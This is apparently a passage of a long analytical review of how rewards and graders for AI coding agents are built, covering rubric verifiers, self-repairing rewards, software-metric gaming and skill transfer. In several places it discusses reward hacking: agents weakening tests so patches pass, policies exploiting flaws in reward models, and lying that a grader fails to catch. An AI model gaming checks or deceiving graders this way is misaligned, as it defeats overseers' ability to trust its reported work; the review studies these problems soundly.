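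*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) also automates writing the criteria. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a rubric for each bug. The criteria cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the bug report asks, whether it cheats (for instance, by weakening tests) and whether it is likely to run correctly. The agent gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then scores patches without running any code, using the same weighted sum as before.

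To test the rubrics, the researchers had two models write 16 patches for every bug in SWE-bench Verified and picked the patch with the highest score. The hidden tests then showed whether that patch worked.

| How the patch was chosen | Bugs solved, Qwen3-32B | Bugs solved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Machine-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Direct rating by a judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
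| Machine-written rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics did better than tests written by the same model. A generated test has to run in the project's setup and separate good patches from bad ones, and it can fail at either. The rubrics were also cheaper, at about $0.29 per bug against $0.52 for writing and running the tests.

Rubrics worked better when the model writing them could read the repository. When the same model wrote them from the bug report alone, the share of bugs solved fell by 4.0 points for one set of patches and 1.4 for the other. With access to the repository, the model could name the method to add and the class to add it to, instead of writing vague criteria about touching the right code paths. Precise criteria like this are easier to grade (the judge gave inconsistent answers on only 2% of them), but a patch that fixes the bug in another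 sensible place will fail them.

The researchers had GPT-5 sort the rubric criteria failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but got low rubric scores. GPT-5 classed 54% of these criteria as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or wrong. If this classification is right, a model trained on these rubrics would get some valuable feedback that tests can't give, and nearly as much useless feedback. Raghavendra and colleagues have not tried such training, and they expect reward hacking to be one of its difficulties.

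The main comparison used hidden tests to decide which patches counted as successes, so it mostly shows that rubrics can predict test results. Only the 54% figure concerns what tests miss, and it depends on one model's assessment of another model's criteria.

### A reward that revises itself

In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also have models test and repair the reward before using it. Their system works on office tasks and other open-ended tool use. One example is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report exists and looks fine, so a simple file check would accept it, and a judge reading it as a whole might too.

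To build the reward, the system has three models each list what a good result requires, first from the task alone and then after looking at a few attempts. Another model call merges the lists into hard requirements, which a result passes or fails, and rubric criteria, which allow partial credit. The system then adds a procedure for checking each item. For the report, the procedure recalculates the completion rate from the source data and records the evidence with the verdict ("expected 78%, observed 92%: fail").

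Next the system tests its own reward by constructing some results that should pass, some that break one requirement, and some near misses. Other models label these without seeing the reward. If the reward's verdict differs from a label, the system tries to repair the reward. It accepts a repair only if the new version fixes at least one mismatch, keeps every earlier match and leaves no case undecided. The system then freezes the reward while the agent revises its work, and changes the reward only between rounds, so that an apparent improvement can't come from a changed standard.

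People supply only the task and its input files, with no reference answer or criteria, which is much less human input than in Huang and colleagues' system. On two benchmarks, Feng and colleagues compared how the finished rewards and the benchmarks' own graders ordered pairs of results. The rewards did not contradict the graders on 82.3% and 80.5% of the pairs. The share of tasks that the agent passed in all three of its runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. The average score (out of 100) rose by 1.2 points on the first and 2.0 points on the second. The 1.2-point rise could easily be chance, as its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 4.0.

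Reward Engine makes many more model calls than a single attempt, so extra computation may explain part of these gains. Feng and colleagues give no comparison using the same amount of computation. A better test of the reward is to compare it with random choice among the same set of results. Choosing with the reward scored 1.8 and 2.4 points higher, which was 26% and 39% of the gain from a perfect choice. The reward therefore contains information about quality, but it misses most of the difference between the best result and a typical one. These results cover only selection and revision, because nobody has yet trained a model on these rewards.

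Feng and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the repair process. First, models supply the labels, and the system keeps wrong labels as firmly as right ones. Second, a requirement that none of the three models proposes stays missing, however many attacks follow. For the web shop, "anything that changes a price must clear the stored searches" would be an excellent check, and the system could probably test it thoroughly, but only if one of the models proposed it first.

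### Comparing machine and expert criteria

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, which cover 5,000 conversations. If machines could write equally good criteria, they would save experts much of this work.

In the most direct comparison, model judges were much less accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves than with rubrics written by experts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already said which answer was better. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair after seeing the instruction but not the answers. Seven judge models picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the experts', where guessing would give 50%. On the coding questions, one judge's accuracy was 59.0% with its own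 rubrics and 88.2% with the experts'.

Using more computation to sample up to 32 machine-written rubrics per question did not help one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy stayed at about 57%. Its accuracy rose to 75.4% when it was given just two criteria from the experts' list. The best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the experts' criteria, and it starts from general criteria that people had written.

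One of the coding questions shows how a machine-generated rubric can go wrong. A user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". This isn't realistic, so the experts' rubric requires the answer to admit it and say which cases it covers. The machine-generated rubric instead required the code to handle all the cases, and it added demands for a particular library and design pattern that the user hadn't asked for. With that rubric, the judge accepted a converter falsely presented as complete and rejected one openly presented as partial. A request to make the shop faster by caching everything could go wrong in the same way.

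The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was longer or better formatted and some where model judges reasoned badly. The judges also date from early 2026 or before. But the gap was nearly as large for the strongest judges as for the weakest, so there was little sign that better models were closing it.

Gunjal and colleagues reached a much more favourable result. They trained models on rubrics for the same medical conversations from different sources and compared their scores on held-out HealthBench conversations:

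| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In this study, the model's criteria were as good as the physicians' when it had a reference answer, and worse when it didn't. The judges in RubricBench had no reference answers when they wrote their rubrics, so the two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Models seem to be good at turning a known good answer into criteria, but much worse at working out from scratch what a good answer needs.

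This matters a lot for software because some tasks have no reference. The developers' fix can serve as the reference for an old bug, as it did for Huang and colleagues' judge, but nothing equivalent exists for a new cache. A similar cache from another project would help, but its code shows only what was merged, not how well it worked afterwards. A model that faithfully turned that code into criteria could reproduce the code's mistakes.

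Experts may not have to write a rubric for every task, however. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), experts graded only about 100 examples and explained their grades. The task was rewriting questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked a judge's scores against held-out expert grades. They then used the judge throughout training, combining its score with an automatic measure of search quality.

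The model trained on a right-or-wrong reward found an answer in the top three documents 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% when the question wasn't rewritten at all. One problem was sparse reward, since only 6.5% of groups of attempts had any differences in score to learn from. A graded version of the automatic measure raised this share to 41.4%, but the model's rewrites still did no better than the original question. Adding the experts' criteria raised the success rate to 74.0%, and changing their share of the reward between 15% and 45% hardly affected the result. So frequent feedback wasn't enough, and the improvement came from the content of the criteria. Bansal and colleagues did not test criteria written by a model, which might have come up with the same four.

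Chen and colleagues' survey contains one theoretical argument for letting machines write criteria. It cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true reward has no correlation with the list's scores. This result is weak by itself, because that reward might be one nobody would want. But it fits the poor performance of Gunjal and colleagues' generic list, and it suggests writing new criteria for each task, which only machines can do on the scale that training needs. The survey also cites a case where simple machine-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

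### Whether the judge has to know better

A sceptic might answer that a judge can only score what it can detect. If a model doesn't detect that a patch's cache will serve stale prices, it won't write a criterion about stale prices or mark the patch down for them.

Defenders of rubrics reply that faults are easier to recognise when the judge answers small, specific questions. Deciding whether a cache is good takes experience, but a fairly weak model with the right tools can search the code carefully to check that every function that changes a price also clears the stored searches. Good evidence supports this. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, judges of every size got better at telling a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered one when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. With Raghavendra and colleagues' software rubrics, replacing a small judge with a much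 stronger one raised the share of bugs solved only from 52.6% to 55.0%. Rubric quality mattered more, as the share was around 43% to 45% with rubrics written by weak models.

Reference answers also help. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with an agent that fixed more bugs than its judge (48% of SWE-bench Verified against 43%). Training on the judge's selections still raised the agent's score to 50.6%, while training on test results alone left it at 46.8%. The researchers attributed that small drop to normal fluctuation, so the 2.6-point gain is modest evidence that a judge shown the correct patch can teach an agent that is better than the judge at fixing bugs.

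Judges make mistakes even with good criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that some judges correctly noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but still preferred it because its explanation was better. A weighted sum prevents this because the judge only answers a separate question for each criterion, and a program adds up the points. However, someone has to choose the weights, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments the weighted sum did slightly worse than letting the judge decide.

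The reply also assumes that quality can be split into parts and scored separately, which may not always be true. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the documents' true quality ranking, while comparing whole documents in pairs gave 0.908. If software design is like legal drafting in this respect, a judge would do better to compare two complete designs for the shop, one with a cache and one with a faster database query. But it would then again have to rely on its own sense of which is better, and it would have no reference answer for a design that nobody has tried.

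## The argument that an objective easy to specify would already be known

Rubrics and model judges both depend on some idea of what good engineering is, and one general argument holds that machines can't usefully supply that idea. It resembles the joke about the economist who ignores a banknote on the pavement because, if it were real, somebody would have picked it up already. The argument has five steps:

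1. If a valuable objective is easy to write down, somebody writes it down, because many people would profit from it.
2. After decades of work on software metrics, nobody has produced an objective for software engineering that engineers accept.
3. So the objective is not easy to write down.
4. A generator that finds only easy objectives therefore adds nothing.
5. A generator that finds hard ones must already have the judgement that the reward was meant to teach.

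An objective here is a statement of what counts as good work, precise enough for a computer to score work against it. The argument applies when a machine must itself determine what good work is, for example how to weigh a faster product page against a month of somebody's time next year. It does not apply to systems like Eureka, because people supplied their success measures.

Others have raised similar worries. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, told AI Impacts that he was sceptical of many arguments about AI risk but found one kind more compelling, in which AI solves problems that people can't, "but only when we know how to specify what those problems are". Richard Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asked whether researchers with 10,000 times more computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to apply them to. In the discussion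 of the online essay *Reward Function Design*, one contributor came close to step 5 by asking why anyone who had perfectly operationalised a motivation would still need a reward function.

### Software metrics and how people gamed them

By the late 1960s, managers routinely counted lines of code, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area*. Lines per programmer per month measured productivity, and defects per thousand lines measured quality. A programmer can improve both numbers by padding the code. If a 1,000-line program has ten defects, spreading the same logic over 2,000 lines doubles the apparent output and halves the defect rate.

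According to the best-known story about this metric (copy posted online by evanfarrar, 2010), managers on Apple's Lisa computer project started asking programmers in 1982 to report how many lines of code they had written each week. Bill Atkinson had just made part of the graphics software six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he wrote "-2000" on the form. After a few more weeks, the managers stopped asking him to fill it in.

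Later metrics had similar problems. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a chapter on measuring programmers' work, lists several of them. (Story points are a team's own estimates of how much work a task involves, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.)

| Metric | What people do when it becomes a target |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Write longer code and avoid simplifying it |
| Number of commits | Save many small, meaningless changes |
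| Story points completed | Inflate the estimates |
| Pull requests merged | Submit trivial changes and avoid complex work |
| Bugs closed | Close the reports without fixing the bugs |

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The metrics had some use before they became targets. TechWell's *The Problem with Software Measurement and Metrics* (2017) notes that lines of code can help with planning, and that teams first used velocity, the number of story points finished per unit of time, to predict delivery dates. But reinforcement learning always makes the reward a target, so a metric that works only while nobody is trying to raise it is no use as a reward.

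Combining metrics hasn't solved the problem either. Some companies use an "Impact" score that combines several facts about a developer's changes, but LeadDev's *Which commonly-used metrics aren’t working and why?* argues that it has the same flaws as lines of code and is harder to understand. Surveys avoid counting, but in *Measuring developer productivity*, Beck and Orosz describe how survey scores at Facebook went wrong once the company tracked them as numbers.

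Metrics can also miss valuable work completely. In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, Dan North describes a programmer called Tim who looked unproductive on individual metrics because he spent his days helping colleagues with their tasks. North thought Tim made the whole team better. The company kept Tim, dropped the individual metrics and tracked the business impact of the team as a whole.

Several well-known engineers have concluded that the search failed. Tom DeMarco, an early champion of software metrics, later asked himself whether his advice had been correct at the time, whether it was still relevant and whether he still thought metrics were essential. *The Measurement Problem in Software Engineering* quotes his answers as "no, no, and no". *A Useful Productivity Measure?* (Shore, 2024) cites a 2003 article by Martin Fowler called "Cannot Measure Productivity" and Kent Beck's more recent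 verdict, "Not possible". The consultancy McKinsey, however, has said that it can measure developer productivity and that nearly 20 companies use its method. Beck and Orosz were responding to that claim.

This history supports step 2 less directly than it seems, because most of these metrics score people, while a reward function for a coding agent has to score a piece of work. Tim's case is a serious problem for a manager deciding whom to keep, but it matters much less for grading one patch. There is less evidence about code itself, but it also supports step 2. Standard maintainability metrics mostly failed to explain Patel and colleagues' results, and O'Reilly's *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code* says tools can score only superficial qualities, such as whether code follows style conventions.

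Engineers do accept test suites as a partial measure of good work, so step 2 also needs a qualification. This fits the argument quite well, because tests are the part of the objective that was easy to write down, and people wrote them down long ago. Tests are also the part that current reward generators handle best.

### Karpathy's remark about open domains

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a well-known description of the problem in *RLHF is just barely RL*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy against a reward model. Karpathy imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, this way. People would have picked the board position they preferred from each of perhaps 100,000 pairs. The resulting reward model would have measured how good a position looked instead of whether it led to a win. Worse, the policy would soon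 have found odd positions that the reward model scored highly by accident.

Karpathy said nobody had yet convincingly shown real, production-grade reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain at scale. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He thought giving such rewards was "not in principle impossible" but would take creative thinking.

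Karpathy's last example, code translation, turned out to be easier to write a reward for than the others. The original program defines what the translation should do, so a grader can compile the new version and test whether it behaves the same. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of reward for code translation, and one of the systems they describe, CoTran, dates from 2023, before Karpathy wrote. Rewards for describing code in words are much weaker, because the systems in the same survey mostly reward overlap with a reference text, which doesn't show that the description is correct.

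The translation example shows that a task with no known objective can later gain one, as happened when somebody noticed that the old program could serve as the answer key. The same idea helps a little with the web shop, since a grader could send identical requests to the shop with and without the cache and check whether the prices differ. This wouldn't show whether the extra speed was worth the upkeep, because that can't be determined from the old shop.

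Since 2024, labs have extended reinforcement learning to a much wider range of tasks than Go, using tests and rubrics as graders. But the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently called resistance to reward hacking a key requirement and said achieving it takes many rounds of work on each environment. Karpathy later put more emphasis on building large and varied sets of environments, and The Decoder, a news site, judged that he did not seem to consider the reward problem solved.

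### Whether anyone needed such an objective

Defenders of generated rewards can challenge the step from 1 and 2 to 3 by replying that few people needed a machine-usable objective until recently, so its absence is weak evidence that one is hard to specify. A manager can work with a rough metric because the manager also talks to the team and notices when somebody is padding code. Training needs a score for every attempt, and nobody looks at most of the attempts. People had little reason to build such a score until AI systems could write useful software.

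Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let p be someone's initial probability that an easily written objective exists, and let q be the probability that nobody would have found it by now if it did. After learning that nobody has found one, the probability that it exists is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.5. If people have searched hard and q is 0.1, the answer is about 9%. If hardly anyone has searched and q is 0.5, it is about 33%. Both values of q are invented. The reply can therefore make step 3 considerably less certain, but it can't show that an easy objective exists.

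There is some evidence that reward design has been neglected. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He is concerned with rewards that would make a very capable AI care about people, and he thinks nobody knows the right one. His view therefore supports the claim that few people have looked, but not that the answer is easy.

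Autonomous driving is a useful comparison because its researchers have needed a machine-usable objective for years. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. This suggests that need alone doesn't produce a good objective. But all the publications they surveyed reported designing rewards by trial and error, so carelessness may explain the flaws as well as difficulty does.

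The reply also gets weaker with time. AI companies now have an obvious use for a better objective and plenty of money to pay for one. Their customers want one too, yet Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) still warns managers against judging AI coding tools by lines of code, tickets closed or surveys. If well-funded teams search for another five years and find nothing, q will be much smaller and it will be hard to blame the failure on a lack of interest.

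### What search can find

Step 4 assumes that people would already have found any objective a machine can easily find. Eureka is a reason to doubt this, since some of its best rewards looked nothing like the ones experts had written. People may be bad at writing rewards, in which case a search program could find useful ones that they missed.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested how bad people are at designing reward functions. They asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train an agent in a very simple simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

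The participants knew the goal and had to choose four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added something to guide the agent, and 16 of the 30 chose a final reward that failed to encode the task for at least some positions of the food and water.

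One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under this sensible-looking reward is to stand at the water drinking forever. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that reaches the food without getting thirsty can eat for about ten steps, each earning 0.7 more than standing at the water would. It then gets thirsty, soon becomes hungry as well, and walks back for nine steps that each earn 1.3 less. It gains about 7 and loses about 12, so it does better by staying at the water.

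Most participants (83%) chose at least some reward values by asking how good each situation was on its own. This often went wrong because training maximises the total reward over a whole attempt. It is easy to make a similar mistake with process rewards for software. If an agent gets a small reward every time it runs the tests, it may get the highest total by running them repeatedly instead of finishing the patch.

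The participants had only an hour, and most were students, so experienced engineers might do better. Even so, the study is good evidence that people's failure to write a working reward is a poor guide to whether the objective is hard to state, since the objective here fitted in one short sentence.

That same fact limits how far the study supports the case for search. A program could have fixed the participants' rewards by trying many sets of numbers and measuring how long the agent stayed fed. Software engineering has no comparable measure that people agree on. Engineers could reject candidate objectives that look bad, but velocity looked reasonable until teams had to meet targets for it. To discover such problems, the search would have to train a policy on each candidate and have someone judge the resulting software, which requires the judgement that was missing in the first place.

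Another of Booth and colleagues' experiments suggests that a reward found by search may work well in one training setup without being a good description of the task. They tried 5,196 reward functions in the same grid world and ranked them by how well the agent did. When they changed the learning rate or how heavily the agent discounted later rewards, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order).

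So search refutes step 4 when people supply the objective and the machine has to find a reward for it, but not when the machine has to find the objective.

### Objectives that cost too much to measure

A more promising reply is that engineers do know the objective, or something close to it, but haven't used it as a metric because they couldn't afford to measure it. For example, they could track what each change costs and earns over the life of the program, or have three senior engineers study each patch for a week. Either would cost far more than counting lines of code, but both objectives are easy to state, so step 3 fails if either is good enough.

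Kent Beck's account of measurement in *First principles first* fits this explanation. He describes a chain from effort to output, then to outcome (what users do differently) and finally to impact, which is roughly profit. Measures taken early in the chain are easy to collect but also easy to game, while later ones are harder to distort but hard to trace to a cause. If the web shop's profits rise in the year after the cache is added, the cache may have helped, or the increase may have come from strong Christmas sales.

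AI could lower the cost and make causes easier to identify. An agent can review a patch in detail for very little money. It can also run experiments that no company would pay people to do, such as building the shop with and without the cache and then making the same hundred later changes to each version. Because the versions differ only in the cache, any difference in the work they need is much easier to explain. Patel and colleagues ran a short version of this experiment.

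This reply largely answers step 3 where the cost is labour, because AI makes labour cheaper. It also avoids step 5, since the machine only has to measure an objective that people have already chosen. But some of what engineers care about depends on events outside the code. An agent can invent a nightly import of supplier prices and test whether the cache survives it, but it can't observe what this shop's suppliers will do next year.

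Costs that build up slowly are a problem for the same reason. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* (2026), James Shore models costs over 120 months. In one scenario, they stay within $100 of the baseline from month 47 to month 58 but reach about twice the baseline by month 120 ($11,992 against $6,183). If real projects behave like the model, a simulation that stops after the equivalent of five years would show almost no harm, and the results of a longer one would depend heavily on its assumptions about later changes.

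The objective may not be completely known either. A shop can use profit to decide how much a faster page is worth compared with a developer's time. But an open-source project has no profit, and a company may care about its customers' privacy beyond what a leak would cost it. Somebody still has to decide those things, although writing down a few such decisions is a much smaller job than completely defining good engineering.

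### Quality that people recognise but can't define

The argument also assumes that somebody has to write the objective down. A reward model can instead learn from people's choices, even when they can't define what makes one piece of work better than another. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* says people developed this method partly because many objectives, such as choosing the better of two backflips, are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward. If this works for software, step 3 can be true without causing trouble, because step 4 wrongly assumes that a generator has to find a written objective.

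Karpathy accepted part of this while criticising RLHF. He thought RLHF helped because choosing the best of several answers is much easier than writing the ideal one. Someone who cannot write a good poem about paperclips can still pick a good one from a few candidates.

Some evidence also suggests that language models have learned more about good design than they normally use. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* (2026) criticizes AI-written code for faults such as unexplained numbers written directly into it. But it also reports that when one model, 5.6 Ultra, was asked to look hard at a difficult design problem, it produced a good design that fit the problem well. This is one programmer's experience, so it proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the idea that models already have some knowledge of quality that training could bring out more reliably.

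A reward learned from examples is only as good as the judgment of the people who supply them. METR's maintainers rejected many human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so even experts give a noisy signal about ordinary patches. More examples can average out random disagreement but can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share, such as approving a neat-looking cache whose problems appear a year later. A learned reward is still a proxy, and Karpathy's objection that policies find answers the proxy wrongly scores highly applies to software as much as to Go.

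This reply therefore refutes the assumption that an objective has to be written before a machine can use it. It gives a usable reward for qualities that a reviewer can see in the finished code. For other qualities, the examples would have to come from people who had seen how the software held up over time, and there are far fewer such people.

### How good the grader has to be

Step 5 treats judgement as something that a generator either has or lacks. In practice, a grader only needs to be somewhat better at judging the work than the policy is at producing it. It needs to pick the better of two attempts often enough for training to improve the policy, but it doesn't need a standard for perfect engineering. The process can then continue with the policy's improved attempts.

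The grader can have this advantage even if it is the same model as the policy. It can spend an hour checking a patch that took ten minutes to write, and notice mistakes it usually makes when writing. The model can already make these judgements, but they take a lot of time and compute. Training on the results of those checks could teach the model to get the patch right the first time, which would be useful even though the grader learned nothing new. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a weaker judge's selections improved a stronger agent, although their judge had seen the correct patch.

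Step 5 is therefore wrong if it means that a generator with the right judgement makes the reward pointless. A narrower version still holds, because any grader can score only what it detects. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea but is the same reward as a penalty for getting caught lying, since the penalty applies only when the grader catches the lie.

How far the process can go depends on whether the grader improves along with the policy. A grader that catches most of the careless caches a policy writes today may miss subtler faults in the ones it writes next year. Training will then stop helping unless someone supplies a better grader. If checking a design stays easier than producing it, the progress that improves the policy should also improve the grader enough to keep up. People disagree about whether checking stays easier in engineering, and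 it is least obvious for designs that nobody has tried.

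## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Models might become good engineers without anyone building a grader for good engineering. They could train on a huge number of tasks that a program can grade and gain skills that also improve work no program can grade. Researchers call this transfer.

In the web shop's case, the model might first fix thousands of bugs that come with tests, including some where a cache serves old data. To fix those, it has to find every piece of code that changes the stored data. A model that does this by habit could also do it before writing its own cache, and then pick a design that makes price changes easy to track.

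### Why skill might carry over

Current models learned to reason in roughly this way. Labs rewarded them for right answers to maths and coding problems. Karpathy, quoted by Barber and Denain, observed that models trained on such tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Nobody had to score these strategies, which became more common because they led to right answers.

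People who expect broad transfer also point to the variety of training tasks. If every task is to fix a flipped comparison in a Python file, a model can do well by looking for flipped comparisons. Across a hundred thousand varied tasks, no such trick works often enough, but habits like rechecking an assumption help on nearly all of them. Pretraining has also exposed the model to a lot of design advice and many accounts of failed projects, so the checkable tasks may only have to teach it to use that knowledge.

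The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. Lean can check a finished proof but not whether a half-formed construction is promising, so the AI had to find a good idea before there was anything to check. This is a lot like choosing a design.

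A bad idea in mathematics usually leads to no proof, so a reward for finished proofs also trains the choices that lead to them. This supports the claim that models can learn judgement nobody scores directly, provided that the final check depends on it. In software engineering, whether a patch passes today's tests depends only slightly on how easy it will be to maintain. A badly designed cache, for example, can still pass all its tests.

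The evidence from software is weaker. Wei and colleagues' self-play model coped with a new kind of bug description, but tests still graded its repairs. The better code quality that METR found in Claude 4.5 Sonnet could also come from transfer, but Anthropic may have trained for it directly.

### How Ruthenis's predictions have held up

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite forecast in *A Bear Case* (2025), predicting that reinforcement learning on language models would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis thought extra techniques, such as having AI models give the feedback, might help by a fixed amount, but expected models to become reliable tools for particular tasks and to fail outside them.

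One of his reasons is that he sees a model's abilities as a set of isolated problems whose solutions were in the training data, along with close variants of each. This would explain why a model can do one task but fail at a very similar one, when any person who could do the first could also do the second. He also thought that models lose track of a task once it gets complicated enough, and that this was why software agents failed in complex codebases. In his view, further progress had given models more templates to work from without fixing this.

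Some of his claims now seem outdated, such as his claim that game-playing agents get stuck in loops and escape only by accident. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models may have memorized advice from the internet. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of a sequel that came out in 2026 (top human players win about 95%). A model that could only repeat familiar solutions should have done much worse, unless OpenAI had trained it on very similar games.

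Ruthenis also expected reports of AI innovations to turn out misleading or cherry-picked, because people were doing the hard work of choosing the problem and picking the good ideas out of the model's output. That was a reasonable criticism of the examples he looked at in early 2025, but it doesn't apply to a proof that passes Lean, since a generous reader can't make a wrong proof pass.

Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. He was roughly right, though perhaps a little early. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. But Ruthenis did not expect mathematics to be solved, and he said that if it were, the rest of his predictions might fail too. P versus NP is still open, so mathematics isn't solved, but models have come much closer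 than he expected, and by his own reasoning we should trust his other predictions less.

His central prediction, about work that is hard to verify, has held up better. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed models were strongest at well-defined work like coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. None of the six could reliably meet Epoch's standards.

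This doesn't show that transfer failed, though. Suppose training on checkable tasks raises a model's score on those tasks from 40 to 90, and its score on open-ended tasks from 30 to 55. (These numbers are invented.) The gap between the two has grown from 10 points to 35, but half of the improvement carried over:

transfer = (change in open-ended score) / (change in checkable score) = 25/50 = 0.5.

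Measuring transfer requires scores from before and after training that includes no open-ended work. Epoch compared finished models, so its test can reveal a gap but can't measure transfer. Outsiders have trouble running a better test. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra points out that a transfer test requires knowing what the model trained on, which the labs don't disclose.

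### How much engineering still needs a person

Ruthenis doubted that models would automate software engineering. He expected very useful tools by the 2030s, but not "autonomous 10x engineers". He distinguished an AI that replaces a junior developer from a senior developer who uses AI to do the work of a team. Companies need fewer junior developers in both cases, but only the first requires an AI that can finish a job by itself.

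Google DeepMind's engineering currently looks more like the second case. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The Chinese news site Huxiu's article *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) gives DeepMind's internal figures as of September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote core modules.

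AI generates 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers then review that code, so the share is a poor guide to how much engineering AI can do alone.

The 88.1% figure probably overstates how often the AI lacked the necessary skill. The definition counts a developer who asks for three rounds of changes the same as one who rewrites the AI's core design by hand, but the first may only be working out what they want, as they would with a human colleague. The published percentages don't separate these cases, which have very different implications for transfer. The AI may already have good engineering judgement if people mostly supply preferences and local facts, but if they mostly reject bad designs, training on checkable tasks hasn't taught it enough.

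Ruthenis's prediction also extends years into the future, while DeepMind's figures cover a single month. The figures are good evidence that current models don't yet do most of the engineering at one leading lab by themselves, but they are weak evidence about what models will do in 2030.

### Who builds the training tasks

If skill transfers only partly, labs can compensate by training on more kinds of work, and progress then depends on the supply of good training environments. Barber and Denain's interviews are useful because most of the market for these environments is hidden from the public.

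Specialised startups build many of the environments. Firms that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, now sell environments too, and their main advantage is staffing large projects quickly. The labs also have their own teams, which saves them the suppliers' margins and keeps their training priorities secret. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products' edge cases. Barber and Denain think some probably already help build tasks, although the details of these partnerships are not public.

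Money doesn't seem to be the main limit. According to the news site The Information, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, far less than OpenAI's projected 2026 spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000.

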